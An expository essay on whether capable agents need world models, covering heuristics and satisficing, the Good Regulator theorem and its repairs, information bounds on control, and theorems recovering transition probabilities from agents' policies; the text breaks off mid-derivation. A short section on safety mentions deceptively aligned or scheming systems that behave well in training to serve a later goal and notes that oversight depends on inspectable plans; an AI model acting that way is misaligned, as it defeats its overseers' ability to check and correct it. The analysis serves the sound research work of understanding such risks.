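# When simple heuristics suffice and capable agents need no world model

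## Heuristics, policies and three meanings of "world model"

A heuristic is a decision rule that, by design, ignores part of the available information. For example, a driver might take the first free parking space without estimating how many are further on. A world model, in the loosest sense, is something inside an agent that represents its surroundings and that the agent can use to predict the results of its possible actions. Psychologists, economists and AI researchers have long disagreed about when an agent needs a world model and when a heuristic will do. The disagreement now extends to software agents whose inner workings come from training rather than from an engineer's design.

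The usual argument for world models is that an agent that performs well must contain a model of its world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to two psychologists. Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads, on which they can try out actions before taking them. Edward Tolman showed in 1948 that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. This is strong evidence of its kind, much stronger than success on the familiar route would have been, because a rat that had only memorised a string of turns would not have known the shortcut.

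### The lookup table and Garrabrant's question

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, imagine a program that predicts the next board position in tic-tac-toe by finding the moves so far in a lookup table, a stored list of inputs with an output beside each. The program makes no mistakes, yet it seems unhelpful to credit it with a model of the game. According to *Robust Finite Policies Are Nontrivially Structured*, every finite environment has some finite table that comes as close as one likes to the best possible performance, so a high score alone establishes nothing about what produced it.

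In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Agent structure problem*, a short reference page, calls the claim that it does a "pre-formal conjecture", meaning that nobody has yet stated it precisely enough to prove or refute. *Towards a Formalization of the Agent Structure Problem* (Altair, 2024) gives a working description of the architecture, with a world model that is updated by observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of candidate actions, and a representation of values used to choose among the predicted outcomes.

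Defenders of the conjecture have several replies to the lookup table. One is that somebody had to fill it in. If finding the right entries required an agent, then the agent-like architecture exists in the table's history. Garrabrant's question allows this answer, but we learn little from it about the table itself.

Another reply is that a lookup table has a minimum size, which *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates. If a black box has answered *n* test inputs correctly, and all the inputs and outputs are distinct, a table must hold 2*n* entries. These take up at least 2*n* log₂(2*n*) bits even under the most efficient coding, or about 22,000 bits for 1,000 tests. A shorter program that passes every test cannot be a lookup table, though it might still give wrong answers on untested inputs.

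A table also runs out of entries as its environment grows, and from then on it can only repeat some default action. *Robust Finite Policies* uses this fact to prove that a system whose performance grows faster than that of any fixed action must have at least two separate loops in its internal wiring. The proof infers internal structure from performance, but that structure is far short of a world model.

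Altair briefly gives a different example that none of these replies addresses. In a maze without loops, the rule "stay against the left wall" always leads to the exit. The rule uses no map. It is also only a few words long and works in mazes of any size, so neither limiting length nor requiring robustness excludes it. Altair concludes that the conjecture needs a diverse class of environments. In other words, a capable agent needs no map in some environments, and we can ask which ones.

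### A robot in a four-room building

Asking that properly takes some vocabulary. Picture a robot in a building with four rooms, A, B, C and D, arranged in a ring, with a door between each room and the next. The robot's *environment* is the building as far as it matters to the task. The *state* is the room the robot is in, and its two possible *actions* are to go clockwise and to go anticlockwise. The door from A to B sticks, and on four attempts in ten the robot stays where it was. The other doors always open. These facts are the *transition probabilities*, the chances of each next state, given the present state and the action taken:

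$$P(B \mid A, \text{clockwise}) = 0.6, \qquad P(A \mid A, \text{clockwise}) = 0.4,$$

and a probability of 1 for every other move.

A *policy* is the complete mapping from what the agent has observed, and its goal if it has one, to what it does. If the robot is in A and its goal is to reach C within two moves, a good policy sends it anticlockwise through D, because that route always works, while the route through B works six times in ten. A policy describes only behaviour, so two robots can have the same policy but different machinery.

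In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists uses ranging from learned simulators to video generators. Three meanings are relevant to the argument from performance.

A *recoverable model* is information about the environment's dynamics that an outsider could work out from the agent's policy. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use a similar sense in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as any estimate $\hat{P}$ of the transition probabilities with bounded error, $|\hat{P} - P| \le \epsilon$, and prove that such an estimate can be derived from the policy of any agent competent at enough multi-step goals. Suppose the robot predicts nothing and uses a sensor to detect its present room, then looks up its move in a table of sixteen entries, one for each pairing of present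 room and destination. An outsider who knows that the robot is competent, and sees it go anticlockwise from A when the destination is C, can conclude that the doors on the route through D are together at least as reliable as those on the route through B.

A *state representation* consists of internal variables that track the present condition of the environment. Li and colleagues restrict themselves to this meaning and define it exactly. Observation turns a state of the world *w* into an input α(*w*), and the first layers of the network turn that input into internal activity *f*₁(α(*w*)). The activity contains a model of some feature φ of the world if a simple function *g*, usually a linear one, can read the feature off:

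$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w).$$

They call the model *learned* only if no equally simple function could compute the feature from the raw input. The robot with the table fails this condition because its sensor already reports the room.

A robot vacuum cleaner with a camera could pass. Suppose its network converts images into a variable for the current room, and the robot always drives clockwise and raises its suction in room C, which is carpeted. It keeps track of where it is, but because it never changes direction, nobody could learn from its policy how often the door in room A sticks.

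A *model used for planning* is an internal predictor that the agent consults to compare the outcomes of possible actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) separates the predictor, which describes how states change, from the planner, which uses those predictions to choose actions. A video generator can have a predictor without a planner. If the robot has both, along with the room sensor, but its predictor dates from before the door began to stick, it will rate the two routes to C as equally good and may well take the worse one. The robot is still planning, but the outsider who studies its choices will recover an outdated floor plan.

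Each robot satisfies one meaning of "world model" and fails at least one other, so evidence for one kind of model does not establish the others. Proofs about policies, in particular, show only that a model is recoverable. Finding out whether anything inside the agent uses that information requires studying its mechanism. The different meanings may explain the "heated conversations" Li and colleagues report, in which it was unclear what the participants were arguing about.

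### Learning what to do and learning how things work

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error, guided by rewards. With *model-free* methods, the agent learns directly what to do. The robot would try both directions from A many times and come to favour whichever brought more reward. With *model-based* methods, the agent learns how the environment behaves and uses that to choose actions. The robot would estimate the 0.6 and then calculate which direction to take.

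*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) explains the appeal of the model-based approach. A policy learned by trial and error is specific to its task, and in the plain version of the method, a new task means learning again from the start. An estimate of how the doors behave can be used for every destination, and practising inside a model spares a real robot some collisions. The drawback, which Richens and colleagues mention, is that accurate models of real systems are hard to learn, and a model-based agent's performance is limited by its model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model and that an agent that keeps looking at it and reacting needs no internal copy.

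"Model-free" describes how an agent learns and does not specify what the agent contains after training. Li and colleagues cite evidence that navigation agents formed map-like representations even though they learned without any explicit model.

### Satisficing, small worlds and large worlds

The case for simple rules began in economics. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon wrote that the standard theory of rational choice requires a person to assign a definite value to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently and, in the usual version, give each one a probability. He saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. In his alternative, later called *satisficing*, the chooser sets an aspiration level, a minimum that counts as good enough, and looks through the options until one meets it.

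Simon's example is a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must answer each before seeing the next. The seller can do this by comparing each offer with the acceptance price. Simon treated choosing a sensible acceptance price as a further problem, and knowledge of the market helps solve it. The rule is simple to apply because someone has already done some of the thinking in setting the price.

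However, satisficing sometimes still uses a model. Simon also applied the idea to chess, where a player looks for a line leading to a clearly won position and ignores finer differences in value. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, and found that in two test positions the procedure cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100. A player who follows those lines still imagines moves and replies, and so plans with both a heuristic and a model. Whether a rule is simple is a separate question from whether it uses a model, although writers on both sides often treat the two as one.

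From the 1990s the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues turned Simon's suggestion into a research programme. They studied rules such as take-the-best, which chooses between options using only the most reliable cue (an observable feature used for prediction) that distinguishes them, and tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option. Their central idea is *ecological rationality*, the study of which decision rules succeed in which environments, and why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* (2024) explains it with birds. A bird that picks insects off leaves does better than one that catches them in the air where most insects are on plants and few are flying, but elsewhere the second bird may do better. Which method is better therefore depends on where the bird feeds.

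This school most stresses a distinction between environments that comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book gave expected utility theory its modern foundation. A decision maker in a *small world* knows all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, while one in a *large world* lacks some of this knowledge. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) makes finer distinctions. A robot that knows its door sticks, but not how often, faces what the paper calls ambiguity, because it knows all the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Chess has fixed rules and no hidden outcomes, but roughly 10¹²⁰ possible games, so nobody can compute the best move from the rules alone. In the hardest cases, even the list of outcomes is incomplete. Savage's example was planning a picnic, and he held that his theory did not apply there.

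Artinger and colleagues reviewed more than sixty years of research and concluded that satisficing usually does worse than optimisation when the risks are known, but can do better than complex strategies in a large world, where the best action can't be calculated. Even where optimisation fails, a particular shortcut may fail too, because its success depends on features of the environment that have to be identified case by case.

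### What safety arguments assume about internals

The question matters in practice for AI safety because arguments about dangerous systems usually begin with a claim about what is inside them. One of Altair's examples is a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Another is a deceptively aligned or scheming system, which behaves well during training because doing so serves a different goal later. People argue informally about how likely training is to produce such systems, and Altair hopes that theorems about agent structure could make those arguments more rigorous.

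The meaning of "world model" matters here because a system that deceives its overseers by planning must in some way anticipate how they will respond, which requires a model used for planning. Showing that an outsider could compute transition probabilities from the system's policy does not establish that it has such a model. Oversight also depends on the system's internals, since inspectors can check a plan before the system carries it out only if the system forms one. Richens and colleagues count better prediction of behaviour in safety-critical settings among the benefits of direct access to an agent's world model.

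An agent is not safe just because it lacks such a model. Two systems can behave identically in every test and still behave differently on new inputs, and *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* gives this as the reason to care about structure. In a maze with loops, the wall-following robot may circle the same block of wall forever without any deception.

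## Theorems that a good controller must model what it controls

The best-known attempt to prove that good performance requires a model comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to change model-making "from optional to compulsory". If they succeeded, an engineer designing traffic control for an airport could begin with a model of the traffic, sure that the work would be useful, and neuroscientists would know before investigating that the brain models its surroundings.

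### What Conant and Ashby proved

Their set-up has three variables. *S* is the state of the system under control, *R* is the regulator's response, and *Z* is the outcome, which *S* and *R* together determine through a function, $Z = \psi(R, S)$. In one of their examples, a hunter fires at a passing pheasant. *S* covers the movement of the bird and the gun, *R* covers what happens in the hunter's brain, and *Z* is a hit or a miss. The state varies at random with fixed probabilities, and the conditional probabilities $p(R \mid S)$ describe how the regulator responds to each state.

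They measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z),$$

which is zero when the same outcome always occurs and rises as the outcomes become more varied. A regulator is optimal if no other achieves a lower *H*(*Z*). This rewards consistency and nothing else, so a hunter who misses every bird also scores a perfect zero. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, allows that Conant and Ashby may have thought that narrowing the range of outcomes was the hard part, and that where the range should lie was a matter of choice.

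The proof starts from the lemma that, in any given state, an optimal regulator may randomise between two responses only if both lead to the same outcome. Suppose the hunter meets two kinds of flight equally often. On one kind, every shot hits, and on the other, the hunter tosses a coin to choose between a swing that hits and a swing that misses. Three shots in four then hit, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.81 bits. If the hunter always uses the swing that hits, the entropy falls to zero. In general, moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one lowers the entropy, so a regulator that mixes outcomes within a single state is not optimal.

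Any randomness that the lemma still allows in the regulator's response does not affect the outcome. Conant and Ashby call it unnecessary complexity and remove it by keeping one response for each state. The resulting regulator is a function of the state, $R = h(S)$. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in one fixed way. Conant and Ashby introduce the word "model" only after this result, calling the regulator a model because its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping".

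### A golfer who need not aim

Thobani imagines a green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. Here *S* is the location of the hole and *R* is the angle, anywhere from 60 to 120 degrees. The simplest optimal regulator fixes the angle at some arbitrary value, say 63 degrees. This satisfies the theorem because the outcome never varies, the response contains no randomness, and a constant is a function of the hole's location. Yet examining the putter would reveal nothing about the hole. The abstract of the 1970 paper describes the regulator as "isomorphic with" its system, which would ordinarily mean a one-to-one correspondence that keeps every distinction, but the proof establishes only a mapping that may erase all of them.

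In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) points out that, at the opposite extreme, a regulator that merely copies its input also counts as a model, however complicated the system. This is because the proof lets the regulator see the system's state perfectly, so the regulator has nothing to work out.

The "every" in the title is also too strong. Conant and Ashby concede that a needlessly random regulator can be optimal without being a model. As Thobani observes, they proved that if a good regulator exists, then a deterministic one exists too. The deterministic one need not be simpler to build, since removing noise from a machine can take extra work.

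People still cite the theorem for what its title claims. Thobani found examples in psychology, neuroscience and robotics, including a 2013 paper by Martin Seligman and colleagues whose argument needed models that can simulate possible futures. In November 2026, *From Maps to Metabolism* accepted without reservation that regulation requires a model and said that a thermostat has a model of room temperature, though it denied that having such a model makes a machine conscious. Li and colleagues were more careful. They borrowed the idea of defining a model through a correspondence, but thought the theorem was of little use for neural networks because its premises are so unlikely to hold in practice. Control theorists later developed a related but more rigorous result, the internal model principle, which has its own assumptions.

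### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth thought the 1970 paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" in mathematics, but that something close to its claim was true. He repairs the claim by changing the set-up in small steps.

It first drops the assumption that the regulator observes the state *S* perfectly. The regulator instead receives data *X* and must act on what it can infer about *S* from *X*. If *X* fully determines *S*, the old proof still works and also shows that the response must depend only on *S*, not on anything else in the data.

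When the data leave the state uncertain, Wentworth replaces entropy with expected utility, the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The data *X* then affect the best choice only through the *posterior*, $P(S \mid X)$, which gives the probability of each state in light of the data. Two sets of data with the same posterior pose the same problem, so responding to them differently would be needlessly complex. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, later proved the same result for entropy. The entropy version is harder to prove because outcomes can be predictable in each case but differ from case to case, which makes the total entropy high.

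Harwood stresses that all this still concerns only the regulator's inputs and outputs. The regulator behaves as though it had calculated the posterior, and so does the golfer who uses a fixed angle.

Wentworth studies the regulator's internal structure by splitting its information in time. The regulator first receives data *X*, stores some information *M*, and loses access to the rest. Later, further information *Y* determines which game the regulator is playing, meaning which responses work well in which states. The regulator must then choose its response using only *M* and *Y*.

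A person studies the sky at dawn and leaves a note for a colleague, who can buy a ticket at noon that pays one dollar if it rains. Nobody knows the ticket's price until then. If one dawn sky implies a 30 per cent chance of rain and another implies 40 per cent, a ticket priced at 35 cents is worth buying after the second sky but not the first, so the two skies need different notes. Because the price could fall between any two probabilities, each probability of rain needs its own note. But if a red sky and a grey sky both imply 30 per cent, the colleague should do the same thing at every price, so the note need not mention the colour. The smallest sufficient set of notes therefore has exactly one for each probability.

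Wentworth's four conditions state what made this work:

1. The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
2. Information arrives at more than one time, and the regulator has to keep the earlier part until it decides.
3. Keeping information is costly, so the regulator stores the least that optimal play allows.
4. Later information can select among many games. Whenever two values of *X* give different posteriors, at least one value of *Y* calls for different play.

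Take any two possible sets of data, *x* and *x′*, and assume for simplicity that each game has only one best way to play. If the posteriors differ, some game calls for different play. The regulator sees only *M* and *Y*, so it can play that game correctly in both cases only if it stored different things. If the posteriors agree, the best play agrees in every game, and a regulator that stored different things would be keeping more than it needs. Therefore

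$$M(x) = M(x') \quad\text{if and only if}\quad P(S \mid x) = P(S \mid x').$$

The stored information corresponds one to one with the posterior. This result is about internals, and each condition contributes to it.

### Environments that break the conditions

Optimal play matters little where mistakes do little harm. If the note-writer rounds 30 and 31 per cent to 30.5, the colleague will occasionally decide wrongly, at an expected cost of at most half a cent per ticket. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the requirement of perfect play with a limit on average regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result. It proves that an agent's memory must still separate situations with different prospects if the agent meets enough choices in which the wrong answer is clearly worse. An agent that performs well but imperfectly must therefore keep the distinctions that most affect its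 results, but it can blur the others.

An agent needs no memory when it can observe everything relevant at the moment of choice. The wall-follower in its maze and the robot with the room sensor can act directly on what they observe. At the other extreme, *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that aren't told which task or environment they face. They see only their own history, so whatever they know about their circumstances has to be in memory.

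How scarce storage is depends on the agent as much as on the environment. With enough room, the note-writer could leave a complete film of the dawn sky, and the colleague could study it once the price was known. The other conditions would still guarantee that the film contained enough information to determine the chance of rain, but not that anyone had worked it out. An inspector looking for a compact estimate would not find one in the film.

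An environment with a single task does not meet the requirement of many games. If the ticket always costs 50 cents, the note need only record whether rain is more likely than not, which takes one bit. If the ticket is free, the colleague should always take it and needs no note. The golf green is a similar case, because the location of the hole never changes which stroke to play. The theorem of Richens and colleagues relies on a variety of goals in a similar way.

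When all four conditions hold, Wentworth's proof shows that the regulator stores knowledge of *S*, which it can do without a model used for planning. A one-to-one correspondence allows any code, including a scrambled one, whereas a state representation in Li and colleagues' sense must be readable by a simple function. The proof also doesn't specify how the regulator gets from *M* and *Y* to a response. The colleague, for example, might look up the note and the price in a printed table.

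### How much information control requires

Wentworth's theorem covers perfect play with perfectly economical memory, and few real systems manage either. An inequality from control theory applies at any level of performance. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, compare controllers that respond to the state of a system with controllers that act without looking at it, as a hand brake does. Call the first kind sighted and the second blind. If *S* is the system's state before the controller acts, *R* the action and *Z* the state afterwards, then

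$$H(S) - H(Z) \;\le\; \Delta H^{\max}_{\text{blind}} + I(S;R).$$

The left side is the entropy that the controller removes. The blind term, $\Delta H^{\max}_{\text{blind}}$, is the most that any blind policy could remove, starting from any probability distribution over states. The last term is the *mutual information* between state and action, $I(S;R) = H(S) - H(S \mid R)$, the number of bits by which seeing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. If a controller removes three bits more entropy than the blind maximum, its actions must therefore carry at least three bits of information about the state.

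The proof considers each of the controller's actions separately. When the controller performs a given action, it does exactly what a blind controller committed to that action would do, though the states on those occasions follow a narrower distribution than usual. It can't remove more entropy from that distribution than the blind maximum. Averaging over all the actions gives the inequality, since pooling the occasions can only add entropy to the resulting distribution. The blind term has to cover every starting distribution because each action picks out a different one.

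A guessing game quantifies this. A computer draws one of the 32 strings of five binary digits, all equally likely, and the player then enters a string. If the two match, the computer prints 00000. Otherwise it prints the string it drew. The player tries to make the printed string as predictable as possible.

A player who sees nothing can do no better than enter the same string every time, such as 11111. The computer then prints 00000 on two draws out of 32, never prints 11111, and prints each of the other 30 strings on one draw out of 32. The entropy is

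$$\tfrac{2}{32}\log_2 16 + \tfrac{30}{32}\log_2 32 \approx 4.94 \text{ bits},$$

barely below the original five. A player who sees the first few digits does better by copying them and filling in the rest with ones.

| Digits seen | Chance of a match | Entropy of the printed string (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 32 | 4.938 |
| 1 | 1 in 16 | 4.851 |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 4.637 |
| 5 | certain | 0 |

The blind player removes only 0.06 bits here, but the blind term in the inequality is a full bit because a blind player could remove that much if the strings were drawn differently. If the computer drew only 00000 and 11111, equally often, a player who always entered 11111 would make it print 00000 every time, removing one bit of entropy. So when a player removes all five bits, the inequality implies only that the player used at least four bits of information, although this player used five. Having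 information doesn't guarantee that a player will reduce the entropy. Someone who sees the whole string and enters its opposite never gets a match and leaves the entropy at five bits, which is worse than the blind player does.

The blind term measures how much the environment achieves by itself when the controller takes a fixed action. On Thobani's green, this term accounts for the entire result, so the inequality allows the golfer to have no information. Earplugs similarly reduce noise without detecting it, whereas noise-cancelling headphones must detect the incoming sound wave to play its inverse. A controller's success is therefore not evidence that it has information until we know how well a fixed action would have done in the same environment.

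Mutual information is also not a model in any demanding sense. Touchette and Lloyd give the example of a system with a single binary digit and a controller that flips it when it is 1 and leaves it alone when it is 0. The digit always ends at 0, and the controller could be just a wire from a sensor to a switch. When both values are equally likely at the start, the controller removes one bit of entropy using one bit of information. This is the most the inequality allows, since no blind policy can remove any entropy from this system.

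### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Researchers in artificial life have built many machines that perform their tasks with no apparent model, and these look like counterexamples to Conant and Ashby's theorem. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) change the definition of having a model and prove a theorem that covers every good regulator.

They describe an agent with internal state *x* in an environment with state *y*. At each step the internal state determines an action, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and the reading and the old internal state together determine the new internal state. Nothing is random. An observer chooses a *good set* *G*, the combinations (*x*, *y*) that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if *G* contains a non-empty set *K* of combinations that the agent and its environment never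 leave once they are in it.

The observer can now read beliefs off *K*. When the agent is in state *x*, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that *K* pairs with *x*:

$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x,y) \in K \,\}.$$

Virgo and colleagues prove that the combinations in *K* stay in *K* exactly when these beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would, meaning that after each action and reading, the new belief includes every state of the environment that the old belief and the new evidence leave possible. It may also include other states, just as a person may forget a detail that no longer matters. Because *K* lies inside *G*, the agent always "believes" that its goal is met. An agent therefore regulates successfully exactly when it can be interpreted in this way. Once the definitions are in place, the proof takes a few lines, because the beliefs are *K* written in another form.

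Virgo and colleagues test the result on a doorstop. It has one internal state and no sensors, yet it keeps the door where people want it, so the theorem applies. The belief attributed to it is that the door's situation is somewhere in *K* and will still be there a moment later, and this belief never changes. The attributed model includes the whole environment, however complicated, but none of that complexity is in the doorstop, and they call such a model trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose internal state changes with every clue as the set of possible culprits shrinks. Many systems fall between the two.

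The observer has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is for, and which set *K* to use when several would do. The same machine has different beliefs under a different *K*. The choice has limits, because whether a given *K* holds the system in place is a physical fact. But the observer supplies the model, which is a description of the environment, and does not have to extract it from the agent. The theorem applies equally to an environment the agent has never been in, provided it would succeed there, so under the theorem a doorstop has a model for every door it could hold.

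The theorem therefore establishes very little about an agent's internals. It shows that an observer can label the agent's internal states with sets of environmental states so that the labels change consistently. The agent can't have more distinct beliefs than internal states, but it can have as few as one. Conant and Ashby had concluded that anyone designing a regulator should begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues, citing the doorstop, decline to draw that conclusion from their own theorem.

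## Theorems that an agent with many goals must know its environment's dynamics

Wentworth's regulator had to store knowledge of its system because later information could determine which of many games it had to play. Richens and colleagues proved a related result for agents that pursue many goals. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its first moves can calculate the environment's transition probabilities. The calculation becomes more precise as the agent masters longer goals.

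### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent always sees the current state. It can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions, so it can recover from any mistake. The four-room building meets these conditions. It would not meet them if its doors wore out, or if it had a staircase that the robot could fall down but not climb.

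The simplest goals are to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues build harder goals by combining simple ones in sequence or as alternatives. In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. *Goal depth*, *n*, is the number of sub-goals the agent must complete to achieve the goal. For a goal with alternatives, *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest one.

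The agent's policy involves no randomness, and its performance is compared with that of the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a *failure rate* δ of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. This must hold for every goal up to depth *n*. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's design or training.

Under these conditions, the policy determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability *P*, with

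$$|\hat{P} - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose an outsider wants to know how often the sticking door lets the robot through from A to B. The outsider sets a goal with two alternatives and no time limit, and the robot's first move commits it to one of them. If that move is clockwise, the robot must reach B on *at most k* of the next ten times it goes clockwise from A. If it is anticlockwise, the robot must reach B on *more than k* of those ten.

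The door opens six times in ten, so the chances of success are as follows.

| *k* | At most *k* successes | More than *k* successes | Better opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.83 | anticlockwise |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.63 | anticlockwise |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.38 | clockwise |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.17 | clockwise |

As the outsider raises *k* from zero, a competent robot switches its opening move at *k* = 6. Dividing 6 by the number of tries gives an estimate of 0.6. This matches the true probability exactly only by luck, because an optimal robot would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.55 and 0.65, a range that narrows with more tries.

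An imperfect robot may switch in slightly the wrong place. With a failure rate of 0.1, it may choose the worse alternative only if that alternative is at least nine-tenths as likely to succeed as the better one. The alternatives are not that close in any row of the table, so this robot would still choose the better one in every row.

Each try involves two sub-goals, making the attempt and getting the specified result, and the opening move adds one more. Ten tries therefore make a goal of depth 21. For a failure rate of 0.1, the theorem guarantees that the error is no larger than this:

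| Goal depth | Tries | Error if *P* = 0.5 | Error if *P* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.047 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.024 | 0.005 |

The errors in the last column are smaller, but they are large compared with the probability. At depth 101 the possible error exceeds *P*, so the guarantee holds even for an agent that treats a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible. In 50 tries such an event probably won't happen, and the best bets are the same as if it never could. Guaranteeing an error of no more than a tenth of *P* would take goals of depth about 22,000. An agent can therefore be very capable by this standard and still know nothing about rare accidents.

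Long goals can make up for poor performance. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but does so on every goal up to depth 1,001, its behavior reveals a probability of one half to within 0.071. This guarantee is slightly tighter than the one for an agent that achieves nine-tenths of the best rate on every goal up to depth 101.

The method depends on varying the threshold *k*. *What Capable Agents Must Know* proves that bets on whether single events will happen do not in general reveal their probabilities, even if the agent always bets correctly. A robot that bets on a door opening would make the same bet whether the probability was 0.6 or 0.9. But if the robot can choose between betting on the door and a series of lotteries with known odds, the odds at which it switches to the lottery show how likely it thinks the door is to open. Ten evenly spaced lotteries are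 enough to find this probability to within 0.05.

A robot that was wrong about its door would fail at some of its goals, so this estimate has to match the environment, unlike the beliefs an observer could attribute to the doorstop.

### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

A robot in A that must be in B after one move should go clockwise whether the door opens 60% of the time or 1% of the time, because going anticlockwise never leads there. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent is *myopic*, meaning that it performs optimally on every goal about the next step, its policy places no limit on any single transition probability.

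The proof imagines an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every policy is optimal there, whatever the transition probabilities are, so observing a policy can't rule out any of those probabilities. Actions in real environments have different effects, but the argument still works if we mix a small amount of the real environment's dynamics into the imagined one. The agent's actual choices are then still the best available, and the transition probabilities change very little.

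A myopic policy still contains some information. If the agent goes clockwise to reach B, we can infer that clockwise is at least as likely to lead there as anticlockwise. The agent has to rank its actions correctly, but it doesn't need to know how likely any of them is to work.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each length. They then gave the agents goals of various depths and tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

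With goals up to depth 50, the mean error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. For the most experienced agents, increasing the depth from 10 to 100 reduced the error from 0.066 to 0.032, but increasing it to 600 only reduced the error to 0.031. The remaining error probably came from mistakes in what the agents had learned. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials is off by about 0.03 on average.

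Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main condition, yet the method still worked. *What Capable Agents Must Know* later explained why by proving that a limit on average regret is enough for the method to work, even for random policies. The paper's bound on the average error includes a part that doesn't shrink as goals get deeper, because an agent can do well on average while knowing nothing about a few transitions.

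A more serious limitation is that the experiment used model-based agents, so it doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would come to contain one. The experiment is still good evidence that the method can recover a model from behaviour, because the method used only the agents' choices.

### Random agents, blind agents and simpler goals

Real agents often have stochastic policies and seldom observe their whole environment. Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to both cases in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

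The estimate is less accurate if the robot can choose at random. A robot that tosses a coin between the two alternatives achieves at least half the best possible success rate, but its choices give no information about the door, so Cifuentes has to assume a failure rate below one half. For a failure rate of 0.1, a probability of one half and a depth of 101, the bound on the error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12. The bound still falls towards zero as the goals get deeper.

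More surprisingly, Cifuentes proves that the same guarantee holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or none of it. Suppose the robot's room sensor is broken. If it moves at random, it will eventually have gone clockwise from A ten times, and the goal depends on where the robot actually went, whether or not it noticed. Moving at random is therefore as good as any other way of pursuing either alternative. The robot may never know that it has achieved its goal, but it must know how reliable the door is to choose the right opening move.

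Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains how it depends on the choice of goals. If the goals concerned what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal while knowing nothing about the building. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking a long time, because wandering would no longer be good enough. A blind robot also cannot learn about the door for itself, so the theorem describes what it would need to know without implying that it could find out.

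Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent must master. In the original proof, each goal includes every order in which the successes and failures could occur, or 1,024 orders for ten tries. The new proof uses goals with only two alternatives, a run of successes and a run of failures. For our door, 17 successes in a row are more likely than ten failures in a row, but 18 successes are less likely. From an optimal robot's choices between these runs, we can infer that the door's reliability is between 0.591 and 0.601. Counting successes in 18 tries would leave a range about five times as wide.

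However, the robot would succeed at these goals only about once in 10,000 attempts, and the chance of 18 successes differs from the chance of ten failures by only about three in a million. A robot that learned the right choice by trying both would need tens of millions of attempts. If it already knew how reliable the door was, it could easily calculate the answer. Knowing the probability is by far the most efficient way to choose well for goals like these, although no theorem proves that the agent must use it.

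### What a single reward requires

Most reinforcement learning uses a reward rather than a long list of goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much an optimal policy for one reward reveals about its environment. They considered policies without memory or randomness, which assign one action to each state. There are $m^n$ such policies, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* is the number of actions.

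They represent complete ignorance with a *uniform prior*, which treats all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. They then show that each policy is best in an equal share of these environments. If we swap the effects of the actions that any two policies choose in every state where they differ, the second policy becomes best wherever the first was. Swapping back reverses the change, so the two shares must be equal. Ties between policies are so rare that they don't affect the calculation.

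Learning which policy is optimal therefore cuts the possibilities by a factor of $m^n$, which gives

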